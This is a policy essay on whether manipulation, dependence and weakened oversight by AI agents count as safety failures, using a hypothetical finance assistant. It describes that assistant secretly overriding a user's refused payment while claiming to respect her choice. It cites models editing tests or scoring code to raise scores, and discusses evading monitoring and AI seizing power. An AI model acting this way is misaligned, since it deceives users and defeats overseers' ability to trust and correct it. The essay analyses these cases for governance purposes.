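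The tiers for loss of control cover models that can deceive people, evade monitoring or act without permission. They measure a model's ability to escape control, so they would not include a case where a reviewer approves an insurance cancellation in four seconds.

OpenAI's incident plan may cover a wider range of harms. Staff can learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, the press or users' support tickets. They then assess its severity, look for the root cause and decide whether the law requires a report. A message like the one Allan Brooks sent to the support team could therefore start an investigation, if staff recognised severe psychological harm as a safety incident.

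### What tracking a risk can do

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how a threshold can trigger action. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its top level for cyberattacks. Because of this doubt, OpenAI paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards. A worrying result on manipulation could not have triggered the same rule.

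OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework for the safety evidence it wants before large training runs. OpenAI's safety news page, *Safety*, lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

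OpenAI published a new Model Spec on 29 October. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents the spec as guidance for situations that a model's instructions don't cover. The spec's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that followed this value would avoid manipulating its users or making them helpless. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that the new version includes a principle of cooperating with human monitoring, correction and shutdown.

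OpenAI's new Model Spec may change behaviour less than its reorganisation suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds it close to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The Spec gives OpenAI a target for training but doesn't set a level of failure at which it must withhold a model.

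OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists six categories of routine safety tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance, self-harm and eating disorders. Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so the scores don't show how often a teenager would get a bad reply. OpenAI also intends its models not to encourage relationships that are exclusive or create dependence, whatever the user's age. The company therefore already calls dependence a safety matter, but it has not set the kind of threshold for it that delayed Astra.

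### The five criteria applied

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

1. *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: tests of what a model can do closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: a plausible scenario would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
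4. *Net new*: nobody could have caused the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The table below applies these criteria to the evidence on manipulation, dependence and weakened oversight. OpenAI has not published such a scoring, so the verdicts are debatable.

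| Criterion | Manipulation | Dependence | Weakened oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Met, for example through mass fraud | Met, if a service that millions need fails | Met, if an agent controls something dangerous |
| Measurable | Not met: tests measure changed opinions and choices, not severe harm | Not met: it develops in users over weeks | Not met as worded: tests measure the reviewer, not the model |
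| Severe | Doubtful, except for very large campaigns | Doubtful, except for very large services | Met in a few settings, such as power grids |
| Net new | Probably met: tailored conversation now costs almost nothing | Doubtful: companion apps existed before 2021 | Doubtful: pilots and plant operators already trusted automation too much |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually not met: opinions drift back | Usually not met: it builds slowly and many people stop | Not met by the decline itself, but met by some accidents it allows |

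All three fail the second criterion, which requires a test of capability. They can still be measured. For example, a company can plant dangerous commands and count how many a reviewer catches, as Anthropic did. But this tests a person working with a model, so the result could be worse than the year before because the reviewer had stopped paying attention, even if the model hadn't changed.

OpenAI's severity threshold excludes most of the harms people fear from manipulation. A campaign that changed the result of a national election would not meet its definition unless it also led to thousands of grave injuries or enormous economic damage. Financial harm could meet the definition only on a vast scale. If a manipulated energy contract cost each customer $800, a company would have to mislead 250 million people to cause $200 billion in losses. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold,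 which includes losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident. At $800 each, that would take more than 1.25 million customers, if one faulty update counts as one incident.

Dependence could cause severe harm in total and still fail the fifth criterion. Suppose 100 million people relied on chatbots for companionship, and one in 50,000 were gravely harmed by it. That would be 2,000 people, enough to count as thousands, but the harm might be spread over several years, during which the company could change the product. Studies of dependence do not yet provide a reliable estimate of how often such harm occurs.

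Of these harms, weakened oversight comes closest to fitting OpenAI's existing categories. The company's *research categories* include capabilities that do no direct damage but could undermine the safeguards against tracked risks. One is a model's ability and tendency to deceive the people overseeing it or sabotage its safeguards. OpenAI defines this category by what the model does, so it leaves out tired reviewers, who can undermine a safeguard just as effectively. OpenAI also tracks the risk of self-improving AI, partly because it worries that progress could outpace its current oversight.

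### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, added a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. DeepMind reviews a safety case before publicly releasing a model that reaches such a threshold.

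Under DeepMind's threshold, manipulation could affect whether a model is released, which is not the case at OpenAI. But DeepMind describes the threshold as exploratory, and its public wording includes no figure for a "substantial" change. In the company's investment experiment, Gemini 3 Pro got far more people to switch funds than information cards did. It still takes judgment to decide whether that gap is substantial and whether dividing up imaginary money resembles a high-stakes setting.

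Anthropic has left persuasion out of its thresholds. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged the risk but judged it too poorly understood to support a commitment. The third version, from February 2026, focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research.

Anthropic covers the other harms in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. The constitution uses "broadly safe" mainly to mean not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. It treats manipulation as a matter of honesty and unhealthy reliance as part of caring about users' wellbeing. These labels affect how the company trains its models. They also preserve the division between safety and ethics, except that human oversight falls under safety.

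The AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues at MIT released in 2024, makes a similar distinction. It sorts risks from dozens of earlier lists into seven domains. Overreliance and loss of human agency fall under "human-computer interaction", while dangerous capabilities and risks from several agents acting together fall under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The repository is not binding, but a company that organised its staff by these domains might send a report of a user's dependence on its AI to its design team and never show it to its safety team.

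### What the public rules require

The main public rules in Europe, California and Britain differ in what they make companies do.

| Scheme | Testing before release | Reporting | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories assess manipulation and loss of control | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Signatories hold back unacceptable models; the European Commission can restrict or recall them |
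| EU AI Act, Article 5 | None specified | None specified | A ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers assess risks before sale | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | National authorities can order a withdrawal |
| California's frontier AI law | Large developers publish a framework and follow it | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None before release; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
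| California's companion chatbot law | None | Annual figures on referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 | Injured users can sue for damages or a court order |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary, by agreement with developers | None | None |

The EU code, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names the same four risks that OpenAI later listed. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers efforts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A model that manipulated one household over its energy contract would not meet this definition, although one that did so to millions of households might.

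Under the code, signatories should define measurable tiers for each of the four risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's entry for manipulation has no tiers, which seems inconsistent with this. Dependence is not one of the four risks, though the code mentions public mental health as a consideration when identifying others.

### Bans and serious incidents in the AI Act

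Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI outright and has applied since February 2025. One prohibition covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another prohibition covers systems that exploit people's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances.

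Suppose the finance company also sells its assistant in Ireland, and the assistant persuades a customer in Dublin to switch energy contracts by giving her a false deadline. The ban could apply even if nobody told the assistant to lie, because the Commission's guidance accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training. The case would then depend on whether her loss was significant. A few hundred euros might be, if she was already behind on her heating bills. If the new contract had saved her money, the ban would probably not apply, even though the deadline was false.

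The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If a hiring system unlawfully rejected women, its provider might have to report this through the same procedure as a physical accident, even though nobody was physically injured.

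Like Article 14, this reporting duty applies to high-risk systems, so it has the same delay and probably wouldn't cover the finance assistant. The code of practice may cover a general-purpose model sooner. It explicitly counts serious mental harm as harm to health and gives signatories up to 15 days to report it.

### Two laws in California

California passed separate laws on catastrophic AI risks and AI companionship, both in force since January 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These include weapons, models that escape their developers' control, and serious crimes such as theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The Act has no category for manipulating the public.

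The statute does not define "meaningful" in its oversight condition. If an agent proposed a fraudulent transfer and a reviewer approved it in four seconds without reading it, a developer might say that a person had been overseeing the agent, but a prosecutor could answer that the oversight was not meaningful.

The companion law, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Lawmakers removed a provision against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using an app, so the law deals with crises more directly than with the design features that may make people dependent. It also exempts chatbots used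 only for purposes such as customer service, so a finance assistant that never offered companionship would probably not be covered.

One law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the other requires companion operators to send annual figures to the Office of Suicide Prevention. A company whose general-purpose model also served as a companion might have to report to both offices about harms that began in the same training run.

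### Britain's change of name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute kept studying subjects that many people would call ethical. Its researchers helped run the largest experiment on political persuasion and the month-long trial of friendlier chatbots. The change affected the institute's stated priorities more than its powers, as it could not block a release before or after.

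On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of incidents. If governments adopted it, weakened oversight could be among the incidents reported internationally. The proposal does not currently bind any company, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law.

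### Psychological injury as a product defect

Product liability law lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product. It has gone further than most company frameworks in treating psychological injury as a product safety issue, although it usually applies only after someone is hurt.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida. Her son Sewell Setzer, who was 14, had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot before he died by suicide that February. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This lets a court consider features such as weak age checks without deciding whether each sentence the chatbot wrote was protected speech.

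In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. The terms were confidential. No jury reached a verdict, so the cases did not establish that the design was defective or that it caused a death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. They argued that the company had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence and had failed to warn of the danger. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had misused the product in breach of its terms. Safety engineers would consider that defence incomplete if the misuse was predictable. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, including one from Allan Brooks.

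Classifying an AI system as a product affects what an injured person has to prove. In a negligence claim, they must show that the company was careless. Under strict liability for a defective design, they must show that the product was defective and that the defect injured them, even if the company took reasonable care. The prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to test a model before release, though neither kind of claim requires it to. A court can also order changes to a product.

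The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers death, personal injury (including "medically recognised damage to psychological health"), property damage and the loss of personal data. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

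A customer in the EU could bring a claim under the directive if a false eviction warning from the finance assistant gave them an anxiety disorder that a doctor diagnosed, but not if it only upset them briefly. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as money lost on an energy contract. Even the man whose buildings insurance the company cancelled might have no claim under it for his £9,000 repair bill, because the pipe damaged his house and the assistant cost him only the insurance money. Privacy violations and discrimination alone aren't grounds for a claim under the directive either. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so people with these complaints have to rely on contract, consumer, data protection or equality law.

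## The case for treating these harms as safety failures

Some researchers argue that a developer who looks only for malfunctions and catastrophes will miss many of the ways AI agents do damage. The case for merging rests on five premises:

1. People's judgement is one of the controls that keep agents safe.
2. When a system can act, bad influence turns into damage with no further human step.
3. Lesser harms can add up to a catastrophe.
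4. Keeping ethics and safety apart leaves some problems without an owner.
5. Safety procedures can stop a release, and ethics guidance usually can't.

Suppose a fraudster breaks into a builder's email account and sends one of the builder's customers a genuine-looking invoice for £2,400, with the fraudster's own bank details on it. The customer's AI household-finance assistant compares the invoice with the signed contract. The price matches, but the contract contains no bank details. The assistant asks her to approve the payment, with the note "Checked against your contract". She has approved dozens of its requests without trouble, so she approves this one, and the money leaves her account within seconds.

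### Judgement as a safety control

The customer was the last person who could have stopped the payment, and a phone call to the builder would have been enough. The assistant's note was true, but it made her less likely to call. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this *legitimacy laundering*, in which a system cites a document that lends authority to a conclusion the document doesn't support.

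They also describe *calibration debt*, a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have good reason to. The customer had come to trust the assistant after dozens of correct payments. But if none of those invoices was fraudulent, she had almost no evidence about whether it could recognise fraud. Severe failures may be too rare to correct this kind of trust before it costs someone a lot of money.

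A fault that leads users to stop checking makes every later fault more dangerous, whereas an ordinary fault might lose only one payment. For this reason, Kasneci and Kasneci argue that overreliance is a safety problem and not just a matter of interface design. Their article organises existing research without adding new measurements, and its graph of calibration debt is only a sketch. Experiments provide stronger evidence. In one, Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among the requests they reviewed.

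That evidence also supports an objection. If people check so badly, a company could replace them with software, and damage to their judgement would no longer be damage to a safety control. But software can't do all of the customer's checking. It could compare the bank details with those on the builder's earlier invoices, but not if this is his first. The customer knows whether she ordered the work and whether he has finished it. Someone also has to choose the software's rules and deal with the cases it can't settle.

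The premise therefore still holds when systems are automated, but only where a system's safety depends on someone's judgement. An assistant that flatters a user about her new curtains, for example, does not weaken any safety control.

### Influence that leads straight to action

The assistant made the transfer, so the customer never typed the account details into her bank's app, which might have warned her that the name didn't match. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term *action amplification* for cases where a small error changes a record, a permission or a bank balance instead of producing a wrong sentence.

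The company has to consider what the assistant tells a customer in order to know whether restrictions on its actions protect her. A critic could reply that the company should leave the assistant's influence to the ethicists and restrict only its actions, for example by holding every payment to a new account for 24 hours. That would be a sensible control, but it works only if the customer learns something new during the delay. If she asks the assistant whether the invoice is genuine and it repeats that it has checked the contract, she will lose the same £2,400 a day later.

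Kasneci and Kasneci propose stricter checks for riskier actions. The system may carry out low-risk actions by itself. A person must review the evidence and confirm medium-risk actions, and high-risk actions need verification through an independent channel. For example, the assistant could pay a regular water bill automatically but ask the customer to confirm an unusually large one. Before the assistant could pay the builder at a new account, the customer would have to phone the builder on the number in the contract. The AI model could propose the payment, but separate software would control whether it went ahead.

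This premise applies less well to dependence. If a companion app can't spend money or send messages, any harm to a lonely user comes from the conversations themselves. Its developer would need a different reason to treat attachment as a safety problem, such as the York group's argument that safety assessments should cover psychological harm.

### How lesser harms could add up

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. Discussions of AI usually present it as a sudden event caused by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *decisive* hypothesis and contrasts it with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until something triggers an irreversible collapse. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, manipulation, surveillance and job losses,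 which researchers usually class as ethical or social risks, would be among the causes of an existential catastrophe.

The argument uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. Feedback amplifies a disturbance as it spreads through a network, and if the system passes a critical threshold, it changes abruptly. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. In it, AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens more closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. The scenario shows how problems that a society could manage separately might combine, but it isn't a forecast.

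*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides a similar argument into three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact to make the total much worse than the sum of its parts, and that the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

The second claim depends mainly on harms that reduce society's ability to deal with other harms. Bales suggests four ways this could happen:

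- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and public patience.
- Rich people can buy protection from the damage, so they have less reason to use their power to stop it.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

Overloaded institutions are the easiest case to quantify. Suppose a bank's fraud team can handle 1,000 cases a week. AI-written scams produce 700 cases a week and faulty payment agents produce 600. The team could cope with either problem alone, but together they leave 300 customers a week without help, so 3,000 are waiting after ten weeks.

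Bales sees three ways a weakened society could lead to existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain lasting control over everyone else. Competing groups could hand so many decisions to AI systems that people could no longer correct the results. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too disorganised to resist, even if the same attempt would fail today.

Bales acknowledges that all of this is speculative. The paper argues only that the danger is plausible enough to study, much as NASA studies how a mission could fail without first proving that it will. It focuses on cases where things go badly and sets aside interactions that reduce harm, such as a dramatic accident that might lead to regulation preventing several other harms. The argument therefore does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

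A slow collapse could leave people just as badly off as a sudden one. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which would exclude a gradual build-up of harms, but this is largely a dispute about words.

It is harder to show that a possible catastrophe creates a duty for any one company. Kasirzadeh compares accumulating AI harms to greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but the total changes the climate. Regulators can limit a factory's emissions because they can measure them in tonnes, but manipulation has no comparable unit. Kasirzadeh also leaves open how to set the thresholds at which social risks become critical.

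The accumulation of everyday harms is therefore a better reason for governments to monitor harms across many companies than for one company to treat every misleading note as a safety failure. But it still weakens the claim that people who care only about catastrophe can ignore everyday harms.

### A definition of AI safety based on harm

If everyday harms can contribute to catastrophe, a definition of AI safety that covers only catastrophic harms may leave out some of its causes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a much broader definition, the Safety Conception. Under it, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI.

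They expect many safety researchers to agree with this definition when asked, but find that the field often doesn't follow it. Philosophers distinguish a group's *manifest* concept, the one its members believe they are using, from its *operative* concept, the one that determines how they apply a word in practice. Research on bias or privacy may fit the manifest concept of AI safety, yet people in the field often treat it as marginal.

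Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, an approach known as *conceptual engineering*. They say a good concept should explain what unites the research that people already regard as central to the field. It should also help reduce harm from AI, because a field's boundaries influence which projects get priority and which experts governments consult. They compare their own definition with two narrower ones.

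| Conception | What counts as AI safety research | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI | Work with other aims, such as deciding who may legitimately hold power |
| Catastrophic | Work on catastrophic risks from future AI | Most work on bias, privacy and other present harms |
| Engineering | Work that uses the methods of safety engineering | Philosophical work on whether AI would seek power; proposals to license powerful models |

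On the first test, they argue that the catastrophic conception would arbitrarily exclude much of the field's technical work. Researchers who study how to make a model resist hostile inputs mostly experiment on present systems, and their methods aren't specific to catastrophe. A language model may produce hate speech for the same reason it produces bomb-making instructions, because its training text contained similar material. The engineering conception has a different gap, since engineering methods are poorly suited to answering a central question in AI safety, whether an intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power.

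For the second test, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of these conceptions. The community that ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent should prevent the most harm, because the other two reject some useful projects before considering their merits.

This comparison is nearly true by definition, because it assumes that researchers can estimate how much harm a project will prevent and will choose projects accordingly. Researchers in a real field with a broad remit might do neither. The argument is more convincing as a criticism of the alternatives, since whether a project studies catastrophe or looks like engineering is a poor guide to how useful it will be.

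Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that even a definition this broad is not trivial, because plenty of ethical research on AI has aims other than reducing harm. Some of it concerns justice for people AI has already harmed, or how AI could help people flourish. Other researchers want automated decisions to be explained because they value transparency for its own sake.

This answers the charge of triviality, but it also limits how far the definition can merge the two categories. A project to stop assistants from inventing deadlines would count as safety research because false deadlines often cost people money. But the definition gives no reason to call a deception a safety failure if it wrongs customers without harming them.

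Others may worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, which they doubt.

They recommend that researchers on social and catastrophic harms publish in the same places, and that AI companies not have separate ethics and safety teams. Since they reject the engineering conception, they don't expect everyone to use hazard analysis. Their argument therefore supports a single definition and research community more directly than a single set of procedures.

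### Problems without an owner

After the builder's customer complains, the finance company's security team could point out that the break-in happened on the builder's account. The staff who review the assistant's honesty could say its note was true, and the payments team could show that the customer had approved the transfer. All three would be right about their own part of the system, but nobody would change the note.

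In software design, "separation of concerns" means dividing a program into parts with separate jobs, so that developers can change one without disturbing the others. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics can't be separated in this way. When a coding agent adds a feature, it may also decide how long to keep users' data, whether to record personal details in a log, and whether a blind person's screen-reading software will work with the new page. These choices look like technical details, and a developer may approve the code without anyone having made them deliberately.

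One proposal would have teams list the choices an agent must refer to a person, require the agent to report every choice its instructions didn't cover, and record who approved each change. The proposal draws on 33 peer-reviewed philosophy papers and includes no tests with software teams.

Two large studies examine whether researchers are similarly divided. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified authors by the terms in their papers and mapped co-authorships, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors within the same camp.

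The divide is less complete than this figure suggests. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two camps, and they take this as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But when they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the share was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration has little to do with the divide. The study also left out journals and preprints, where many safety researchers publish.

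Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analyzed the content of 3,536 papers, after excluding 19 of the original 3,555 because their full text was not online. The ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna score each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They then used the scores to sort the papers into four modes of engagement.

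| Mode | What researchers do | Possible benefit | Danger | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | Exposes hidden assumptions | Turns into personal attacks | 32 |
| Disengagement | Leave the other field's arguments alone | Keeps attention on concrete work | Leaves misunderstandings in place | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Work side by side on separate agendas | Makes broad coalitions possible | Misses problems that involve both fields | 72 |
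| Critical bridging | Work on shared problems and state their disagreements | Lets each field learn from the other | May weaken useful criticism | 59 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from irrelevance. Ethics may be irrelevant to a paper on how blurred photographs cause errors in an image classifier. 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers did refer to the other field, usually in passing.

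The researchers checked the model's scores against their own for 272 papers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so their final scores weren't fully independent of the model's. The model's scoring errors matter most for the three small groups, since disengagement would remain by far the largest group even if the model had misjudged several hundred papers.

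Neither study shows that separation causes researchers to neglect harms. Researchers can use work by people they never write with, and two groups that ignore each other can still study the same problem, as these fields do with weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers that connected the two fields on the safety of many AI systems together, but that count excludes any research on the subject that didn't try to connect the fields. To show that separation causes neglect, someone would have to identify a serious harm that neither field was studying adequately and show that the separation was the reason.

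The best evidence for this premise comes from cases where one field's remedy causes a problem for the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model's predictions against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that training a model to be both private and resistant to interference is harder than achieving either goal alone. A team responsible for only one of these goals could achieve it and still leave people worse off.

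Such conflicts also explain why Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour connecting research problems rather than merging research communities. People who disagree about whether superintelligence is a serious danger can still test whether a toxicity filter treats dialects fairly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect that such joint work may eventually bring the communities closer, but they don't make this a condition of collaborating. They leave aside goals that can't be reconciled, and they accept that confrontation may sometimes be more useful than cooperation.

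A company could also solve the ownership problem without merging anything. The finance company could put one person in charge of every message that asks for money, with authority over the security, honesty and payments teams. It might still call a misleading note an ethical problem, but that person would be responsible for fixing it.

### The power to stop a release

One reason to treat these harms as safety failures is that safety procedures can hold up a model's release. OpenAI's cyber threshold delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's release, while the company's Model Spec can't block a release in this way.

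The finance company might tell its assistant to be honest about what it has checked. It could also test the assistant on 1,000 invoices with altered bank details and refuse to release any version that wrote "Checked" on more than five of them without verifying the account. Cheong and colleagues draw a similar distinction for coding agents. Because an agent's instructions state what a team wants but don't enforce it, they recommend adding automatic checks that run before the team accepts a change. They warn that an agent may also alter the checks, citing METR's report that models had modified tests or scoring code to raise their scores. They propose making a named person responsible for the files that contain the checks.

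However, the power to stop a release comes from having a threshold and someone with the authority to enforce it, not from calling a harm a safety failure. OpenAI lists manipulation as a frontier risk but has no tier for it that would block a model. The EU bans some manipulative AI without calling it a safety failure. A company could also give an ethics committee this power.

In reply, supporters of merging can point out that many companies already have safety testers, release reviews and incident reports. Extending these to cover misleading payment notes would probably be quicker than building a second system for ethics. This is a good practical reason to share procedures, but sharing procedures doesn't require a shared definition.

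It also assumes that safety engineers can do the extra work. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI safety navigating the expanding landscape of potential harms*, ask whether people who work on safety-critical systems can realistically take on the less tangible harms of AI. Safety engineers could test the invoice note by counting how often it appears without good reason. But Cheong and colleagues found that ethical ideas such as practical wisdom are hard to turn into requirements or scores, and they would leave choices that software can't check to a person. A release test could stop the next version of the assistant from misleading people about invoices, but someone would still have to decide whether the company owes the builder's customer her £2,400.

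## The case for keeping the two categories apart

Critics of merging the two categories mostly agree that manipulation, dependence and weak oversight are harmful. But they argue that calling these harms safety failures could make the word "safety" meaningless, weaken people's rights, or give engineers decisions that others should make. Some of their arguments are against a single definition, while others are against a single set of procedures or a single research community.

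Suppose a woman who owes £3,000 on a credit card sends her brother £200 a month while he looks for work. Her household-finance assistant advises her to stop until she has cleared the card, and she says no. The assistant says it respects her decision, then cuts the payment to £50 and puts the other £150 towards her debt. She finds out four months later, when her brother rings to ask whether he has upset her. By then she owes over £600 less than she otherwise would.

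### A word that covers everything

According to the dilution argument, the label "safety" is useful because companies can use it to decide which problems to deal with first. Each new kind of harm added to the label makes it less useful for this purpose, and ethical harms are so varied that a label covering all of them would exclude almost nothing and so give no guidance.

Fearnley and Habli count this among the costs of concept creep, the gradual widening of harm-related words. Critics of the trend in psychology fear that wider concepts turn everyday experiences into disorders and make severe cases seem trivial. Fearnley and Habli warn that treating everything in AI as a safety issue could leave the concept "operationally meaningless". They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who said the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit stretched safety beyond threats to life and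 limb to include human rights, the UN's development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun".

Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, used the word just as broadly during the summit. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) quotes her call to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and institutions. *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted separate names for the project of stopping AI from killing everyone and the project of getting banks to use it to make fair loans.

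Albergotti's comparison with workplace safety helps the argument less than it seems to. The US workplace-safety agency can leave most discrimination cases to another federal agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Without a second body, a narrow definition of safety may leave nobody responsible for a harm. When the American and British governments began to treat AI safety mainly as a security matter, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) raised the concern that a narrow approach might leave out bias in automated decisions.

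Reports in a broad category can also be sorted by severity. Suppose the finance company's customers report 40 missed rent or electricity payments in a month, along with 2,000 messages that annoyed them, and staff have time to read a quarter of the reports. Staff will see only about ten of the missed payments if they read the reports in order of arrival, but all 40 if they sort them by severity first. Hospital emergency departments likewise accept patients with sprained ankles and patients with heart attacks, and a nurse decides who is treated first.

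Fearnley and Habli also see an advantage in breadth, because a company that considers many kinds of harm together can notice how they interact and which trade-offs it is making. Dilution is therefore a good reason to reject a single definition, but only a weak reason to reject shared procedures, as long as each report states the kind and severity of harm. The risk of dilution is also some reason for caution about a single research community. Fearnley and Habli connect the widening of "safety" with growing factions in the field, including researchers who work on safe AI but don't want to be associated with the movements behind research on existential risk.

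### When a prohibition becomes a rate

Risk assessment allows some harm in exchange for a benefit, whereas rights rule out certain harms however much other people would gain. A company that assessed ethical harms and safety failures in the same way might start to permit occasional rights violations that it must never commit.

Fearnley and colleagues would let a company accept some risk of psychological harm, which makes sense for momentary irritation but less sense for the woman whose refusal the assistant ignored. Suppose the company tests each new version on 1,000 simulated refusals and releases it if the assistant overrides no more than five. If each of its 100,000 subscribers turns down one suggestion a month, the assistant could override 500 people a month without exceeding that rate. A manager might also defend the overrides on the grounds that many of those people ended up with less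 debt.

Defenders of shared procedures can reply that every test needs a pass mark, because no finite test can prove that something never happens. Even if the assistant overrode nobody in 1,000 trials, the true rate could be about 0.3%, or 300 customers a month. The company uses the pass mark to decide when it has enough evidence to release a version. A shop can budget for theft without permitting it, and the company can likewise release a version without treating the remaining overrides as permissible.

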